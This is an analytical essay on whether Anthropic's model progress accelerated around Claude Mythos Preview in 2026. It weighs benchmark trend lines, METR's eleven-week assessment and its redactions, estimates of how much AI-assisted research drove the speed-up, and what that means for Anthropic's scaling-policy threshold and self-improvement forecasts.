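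Staff surveys may overstate the gains, as Todd notes. In July, METR (2026) instead estimated researchers' productivity from the amount of code they produced. One version of the calculation gave a gain of 2.3 to 2.7 times. METR warned that AI-written code may be wordier than human code, and that some of it is barely useful work that nobody would have done before.

The relevant gain for explaining Mythos Preview is from earlier models. Todd reports that Anthropic's researchers put this gain at a median of 2 times for Opus 4.6. With the two powers above, that speeds up progress by 1.1 to 1.3 times, well below even the lowest slope ratio of 1.86. The contribution to the bend is probably smaller still, because the survey compares Opus 4.6 with no AI, while researchers already had some help from AI during the earlier part of the trend.

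Anthropic's last reason was that early reports of major research contributions by Mythos Preview had not held up. When it followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, and that some consisted of reliably carrying out a plan a person had specified. Anthropic admits to some selection bias, since it concentrated on positive claims. It would have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

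Together, these reasons make an AI-driven doubling unlikely. They are much weaker evidence about whether the faster pace would last, because human researchers could also have found a way to make faster progress for years.

### Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's scale

The jump mostly disappears when analysts compare Mythos Preview with models from all developers. Epoch AI had no official score for Mythos Preview, so *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis published about a month after the announcement, used three methods to estimate one.

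| Method | Estimated ECI | Months ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Published results on benchmarks that Epoch AI uses | 160.35 | 1 (−1 to 3.7) |
| The same, with SWE-bench Pro replacing SWE-bench Verified and a few benchmarks added | 161.5 | 2 (0.3 to 4.5) |
| Conversion from the AECI | 161 | 1.6 (−1 to 4) |

The same analysis puts Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of the trend on the AECI. Both results can be right, because the AECI trend includes only Anthropic's models. The analyst Ramez Naam also converted the scores to Epoch AI's scale and concluded that progress at the frontier had not sped up, but Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to slightly ahead. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Greenblatt questioned whether Naam's analysis was meaningful.

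Mowshowitz thinks the comparison is meaningful but prefers to compare Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models. Those models had weaknesses that lowered their ECI scores, and Mythos Preview presumably shares them. If it does well despite them, forecasters should expect more from later Claude models too. This is sound advice for forecasting Anthropic's progress, but the frontier as a whole could still be on trend. Todd would watch the AECI most closely for a different reason. It probably contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself, and he thinks these skills matter most for automating AI research.

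The two indices provide less independent evidence than they seem to. As a reader of Todd's essay pointed out, a converted score uses the same AECI data as the original. The first two estimates in the table use separate benchmarks, but many of the results for Mythos Preview came from Anthropic's own tests.

Correcting for release dates and benchmark quality could shrink the lead further. *How good is Mythos?* dates other models by their general release but Mythos Preview by its announcement. The model was still not generally available four weeks later, and moving its date by that much would erase a one-month lead. Removing SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, lowers the estimate that includes it by 0.9 points. Anthropic's analysis gave the model's SWE-bench Pro solutions a median 42% probability of being memorised, although its method may be unreliable.

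On the older SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview looks ten months ahead of trend, but this is probably misleading. OpenAI had found flaws in at least 16.4% of the problems, including tests that reject correct solutions. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the flawed problems. Anthropic says memorisation is not the main explanation for the model's gains on these benchmarks.

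### The lead in cybersecurity

Estimates of the model's lead in cybersecurity range from three weeks to seven months. *How good is Mythos?* combined the results available in early May and found that Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead of the trend, a slightly smaller lead than GPT-5.5's. The seven-month figure comes from the cybersecurity index that Epoch AI published in June.

Some of the early tests used a weaker version of the model, and newer benchmarks have since given strong models more room to stand out. On CyberGym, in which a model reproduces known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treats this near-tie as its strongest evidence against a big jump. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, in which case a near-tie there is weak evidence against one. Much of the seven-month lead comes from large gains on ExploitBench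 and ExploitGym, two newer and harder tests of whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

Epoch AI's figure therefore deserves more weight, but it applies to a narrow skill. Epoch AI found the model's advantage in discovering flaws much harder to establish, because Anthropic's partners also began spending far more on searching for them. An early lead in one specialised skill is weak evidence about the general rate of progress, especially when people noticed the model because of that skill.

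### Rival explanations

Todd offers four explanations for the jump. The first is that it was part fluke and part catching up. All four can be restated as predictions about Anthropic's next frontier models.

| Explanation | Type of change | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fluke | Outlier | Scores return to the old line |
| Catching up with OpenAI | Step for Anthropic, little change in the field | Anthropic slows to the field's pace |
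| Unusually large increase in training compute | Lasting or temporary step | The excess stays constant or shrinks |
| General skill at agentic tasks | Slope change on those tasks | The excess grows, mainly on agentic benchmarks |
| AI speeding up research | Slope change | The excess grows on many kinds of benchmark |

Todd finds his first two explanations, which the first three rows cover, the most plausible. The fourth row assumes that a model that learns to plan and correct its own mistakes over several weeks could also do so over several months. One reader objected that junior programmers who handle week-long tasks well aren't automatically ready to lead projects lasting years. Todd doubts the last explanation because the productivity gains are too small, but he doesn't rule out any of the four.

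The best evidence for extra compute is Mythos Preview's price, which is about five times that of Opus. This suggests to Todd that the model is about five times as large. If training compute also rose fivefold, and each doubling adds 1.5 points as in the earlier example, the unusual part of the increase explains 3.0 of the 5.8 points. But developers often train larger models on more text. If the amount of text also rose fivefold, compute rose 25-fold, and the unusual part would explain 6.5 points, more than the whole surprise. The price is too indirect to distinguish between these cases, and it may also reflect scarce computing capacity or a higher profit margin.

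Mowshowitz agrees that size explains most of the jump, and thinks Anthropic learned how to usefully train a model this large. This fits Anthropic's statement that human research was responsible, because that research may have made the larger size worthwhile. After accounting for size and elapsed time, he sees no break in the trend, but he considers the renewed ability to increase size "effectively a trend break" in itself. What his view implies for later models depends on how often Anthropic can afford to repeat the increase.

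### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the new model was weaker than Mythos Preview. On the AECI, Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line through Opus 4.6, well within the error bars. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives it a score of 157 on Epoch AI's scale, only one point more than Opus 4.6. That score made it the third-best model at the time of its release.

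In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls Opus 4.7's score "almost exactly on the line" and takes it as support for the size explanation. If Opus stayed on trend while a larger model scored far above it, the gap between them roughly measures the effect of the extra size. But a specific strength of Mythos Preview would also produce a gap. In Anthropic's test of attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a full working exploit in 70.8% of trials and Opus 4.7 in 1.2%.

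Opus 4.7 is fairly good evidence against a step that lifted all of Anthropic's models. After such a step, its expected score would be 5.8 points above the old line, but it scored 1.0 point above. With a scatter of 2.5 points, that result is almost six times as probable if the old line still held for Opus models as it is if the step lifted them too.

Opus 4.7's on-trend score is very weak evidence against a faster slope. If Anthropic's pace had doubled when Opus 4.6 came out, the faster pace would have had only 70 days to show before Opus 4.7's release, enough to add 2.6 points. A score of +1.0 is only 1.1 times as probable under the old slope as under the doubled one. Opus 4.7 also came out 51 days after Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic, so much of its development probably happened without the stronger model's help. Opus 4.7's score therefore can't show whether Mythos Preview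 speeds up research.

Opus 4.7 also had no effect on the published slope ratios, because Anthropic calculates them only from models that set a new record. Only results from a stronger model could show whether the faster pace was continuing. Mythos 5, released in June, was the first such model. It landed about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview had, and Anthropic concluded that the line had moved up once without becoming steeper.

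## Anthropic's measured speed-up by October 2026

In November METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, so Anthropic's June conclusion that its trend line had moved up once without becoming steeper no longer held. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration. The public evidence for the faster pace is much better than the evidence for its cause.

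### Estimates from August to November

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less firm. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it still found an overall factor above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

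The wording mattered because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites two further estimates of the speed-up from Anthropic's system cards: at least 1.5 times in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in a card for Haiku, Anthropic's line of small models. METR's figure of 1.9 followed. These figures don't establish a steady rise, because the one for Opus 5.5 is a lower bound and they don't all measure the same thing. The August report estimated how much AI speeds up research, while METR compared how fast scores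 rose in two periods, whatever the reason.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that the staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw forecasts of a future model's results. Lorica notes that the staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

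METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, all developers' models | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval is based on METR's main method alone, so it leaves out uncertainty about which method to use. Some reasonable methods put the ratio as low as 1.1, which would barely be a change of pace. METR also based its overall judgment partly on evidence it could not publish, and Brinsa reports that most, but apparently not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment shared that judgment.

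The judgment covers well-specified tasks, where it is clear what a good answer looks like. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding more broadly, as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR is unsure how these scores relate to wider real-world ability, and its own tests of public models found weaker results on work that needs judgment.

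### A step at Mythos Preview or a steeper slope

Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models on METR's graph lie so far above the old trend line that they rule out a single step up at Mythos Preview followed by growth at the old slope. He had always doubted that reading but considered it valid, and someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue for it.

Later models matter a lot here, as the arithmetic shows. Anthropic's recent pace on the AECI is about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier pace of about 15.3. The table gives the expected excess over the old line, in points, under three readings. The last reading comes from dprkay, who redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. The table assumes the jump was 5.8 points, Anthropic's April figure for Mythos Preview.

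| Reading | 7 April (Mythos Preview) | Early June | Start of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step of 5.8 points in April, old slope | +5.8 | +5.8 | +5.8 |
| Slope 1.9 times as steep since October 2025 | +7.1 | +9.4 | +13.7 |
| Step of 5.8 points in April, then slope 1.63 times as steep | +5.8 | +7.5 | +10.5 |

In April, the step and the steeper slope differ by only 1.3 points, too little for Mythos Preview's result to distinguish them. Mythos 5's result then matched what the plain step predicted. With a scatter of 2.5 points, that result is about 2.8 times as probable under a step as under a slope 1.9 times as steep since October 2025. Anthropic's conclusion in June was therefore reasonable, but the evidence for it was weak. By October the two readings differ by 7.9 points, more than three times the scatter, so results from a few strong models can show which is right.

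A high ratio for the year does not rule out a step, however. If Anthropic's models were evenly spaced over the year and the only change was a step of 5.8 points in April, a line fitted to that year would be 1.4 to 1.6 times as steep as the old one, depending on whether the analyst makes the two lines meet. A step alone could therefore explain the figure of at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card. METR's 1.9 is harder to explain that way, though a step could account for the bottom of its interval. If the step were the only change, the ratio would fall as more models were released, to about 1.3 by April 2027.

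dprkay agrees that METR's data rebut a jump alone but finds it hard to do without one, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7, which came out just after it. Model size complicates the comparison. In dprkay's redrawn graphs the recent Opus models rise by 34.8 points a year and the larger Mythos models by 27 to 29. Those two lines would soon cross, so at least one of the slopes has to change. dprkay suggests that Opus has been catching up by learning from Mythos models' outputs, though this seems to be only part of the explanation.

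The last two rows lead to different forecasts. If the slope has been 1.9 times as steep since October 2025, Anthropic should gain about 29 points over the following year. With a step and then a slope 1.63 times as steep, it should gain about 25. dprkay guesses that the pace has only recently doubled and was closer to 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026.

### How much the estimate can bear

The argument depends heavily on a few unreleased models. Their dates are a particular concern because METR may have plotted them by the end of training rather than by release. Suppose ten evenly spaced models lie exactly on the faster line and the last three are unreleased. Plotting those three two months later, to match the others, would cut the ratio from 1.9 to 1.7. If only the newest needed to move, the ratio would be 1.8. Neither correction would remove the speed-up, but the larger one would bring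 it close to dprkay's combination of a step and a more modest change in slope.

METR split the data at October 2025 long after people had begun to suspect a speed-up, which usually makes a break look stronger than it is. An earlier fit by Anthropic reduces this concern. When it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic tried a break at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and found a slope of 28.8 points a year after the break. METR found almost exactly the same pace six months later. The newer models could not have influenced the April fit, so they are a fair test of it. However, that fit gave the lowest of Anthropic's published ratios, and an analyst who had chosen the highest, 4.3, would have been badly wrong.

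It is harder to judge how much of the measured speed-up comes from the index itself. Anthropic built the AECI largely from benchmarks that its own staff follow, and a company can improve fastest on the skills it measures. METR also warns that these benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so fewer hard tests determine the newest scores. dprkay suggests that such indices may tend to produce straight lines because developers and benchmark designers keep reacting to each other, and that the apparent bend may be noise that happens to match what people already believed.

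According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's break in late 2025 also appears in the ordinary ECI, without the AECI or any internal models. The industry's frontier shows no such break up to June. In Epoch AI's scores, the record rose by 15.0 points a year between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, about the same pace as before. If the errors in those two scores are independent, the 90% interval for that pace is roughly 7 to 23 points a year. That range is consistent with METR's ratio of 1.4 for all developers but makes a doubling across the industry unlikely in those months. Anthropic could have sped up while the frontier did not, since it started behind OpenAI.

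Readers cannot check the rest of METR's case. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

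METR's verdict deserves some weight even without the evidence behind it. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, and according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming its own forecast. But METR did not treat the redacted evidence as decisive. It says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

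METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and calls this judgment substantially uncertain. The percentage applies only to the increase in pace. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast, and if progress is 1.3 times as fast, about 1.24 times.

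METR gives AI a smaller role in the acceleration of late 2025, when it thinks other factors were probably important. If the pace has been constant since then, help from AI would have had to grow about as fast as the other factors faded. This could have happened if, for example, gains from catching up with OpenAI ran out as coding agents improved. Alternatively, the pace may have risen during 2026, as dprkay suspects.

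METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but other non-AI explanations remain. Compute for experiments, which is a separate input from training compute, could also have contributed, as could hiring, since Anthropic has added many researchers. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring. One ranked it first, and the other put it in the top two. Another researcher favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

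nostalgebraist's explanation, that reinforcement learning on reasoning reached Anthropic late, also remains possible. The scores alone can't refute this. A new training method and help from AI would both steepen Anthropic's line, and both could have started in late 2025. They should part ways later, since gains from reinforcement learning will shrink once it uses most of the training compute, while help from AI should grow as the models improve. Other companies are a further test. Google found no significant speed-up in its own research by October, which is awkward for the view that AI agents now speed up any frontier developer that uses them heavily.

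If AI did cause most of a doubling, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains the reasoning step by step. Cotra is a researcher at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

1. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all the extra growth. If they used to supply two-thirds of the total, they must now improve 2.5 times as fast, and if they supplied half, 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
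2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and AI does not give them more of it. If labour and experiments matter equally, the productivity gain has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives a factor of 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain must keep growing just to sustain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra arrives at about 10.

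Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is surprisingly close to the measured speed-up. But staff estimates are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey of AI use in May and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

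Measures based on output are lower. Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. METR's July estimate, which started from the same figure, was a gain of more than 2 times from coding agents alone, though this is one researcher's opinion and others at METR disagree. One version of METR's calculation gives a range with 2.5 in the middle. Under Cotra's square rule, a gain of 2.5 would make algorithms improve only 1.6 times as fast. The two figures may be compatible, because internal models have improved since the spring and coding is only part of research. If they aren't, either AI's share is below 80% or research depends more on labour than Cotra assumes.

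### Departure from earlier expectations

According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, an increase of 15% to 30%. METR's figure of 1.9 is a 90% increase, three to six times what Greenblatt expected. Even if only 80% of that increase came from AI, it would be about two and a half to five times his estimate. The low end of METR's overall range, 1.3, equals the top of Greenblatt's.

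The test in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is whether Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every employee do four hours of work in each hour without it. In April, Greenblatt thought a gain that large very unlikely, but according to the essay's full title, it would radically shorten Greenblatt's timelines. Cotra's estimate of 10, which Greenblatt helped model, uses the same idea of sped-up labour, so if it is anywhere near correct, Greenblatt's condition for radically shorter timelines has been met.

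Cotra calls METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and reads it as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in its policy. To meet the threshold, Anthropic must observe or *expect* progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. The AECI alone isn't enough to determine whether the observed pace qualifies, because its interval includes values below and above two. In a securities filing that week, Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

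Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his views. He was surprised mainly that other people were surprised, since the laboratories had been reporting similar things and the Opus 5.5 card had already reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's result was a modest increase for someone who had accepted that figure in September, but it required a much larger revision from anyone who still believed there had been a single step in June.

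Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, less than a year away. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR found no clear bottleneck to further acceleration. But it also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, and its researchers heard only of "signs of life" in this area.

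These forecasts require compounding, in which the pace of progress keeps rising. If the pace instead rose once and then stayed at 29 points a year, each year would bring about two years of progress at the old rate. A year of scores from one company, with a possible jump in the middle, is not yet enough to distinguish the two, so the case for compounding depends on the claim that AI caused the speed-up and will keep adding to it.
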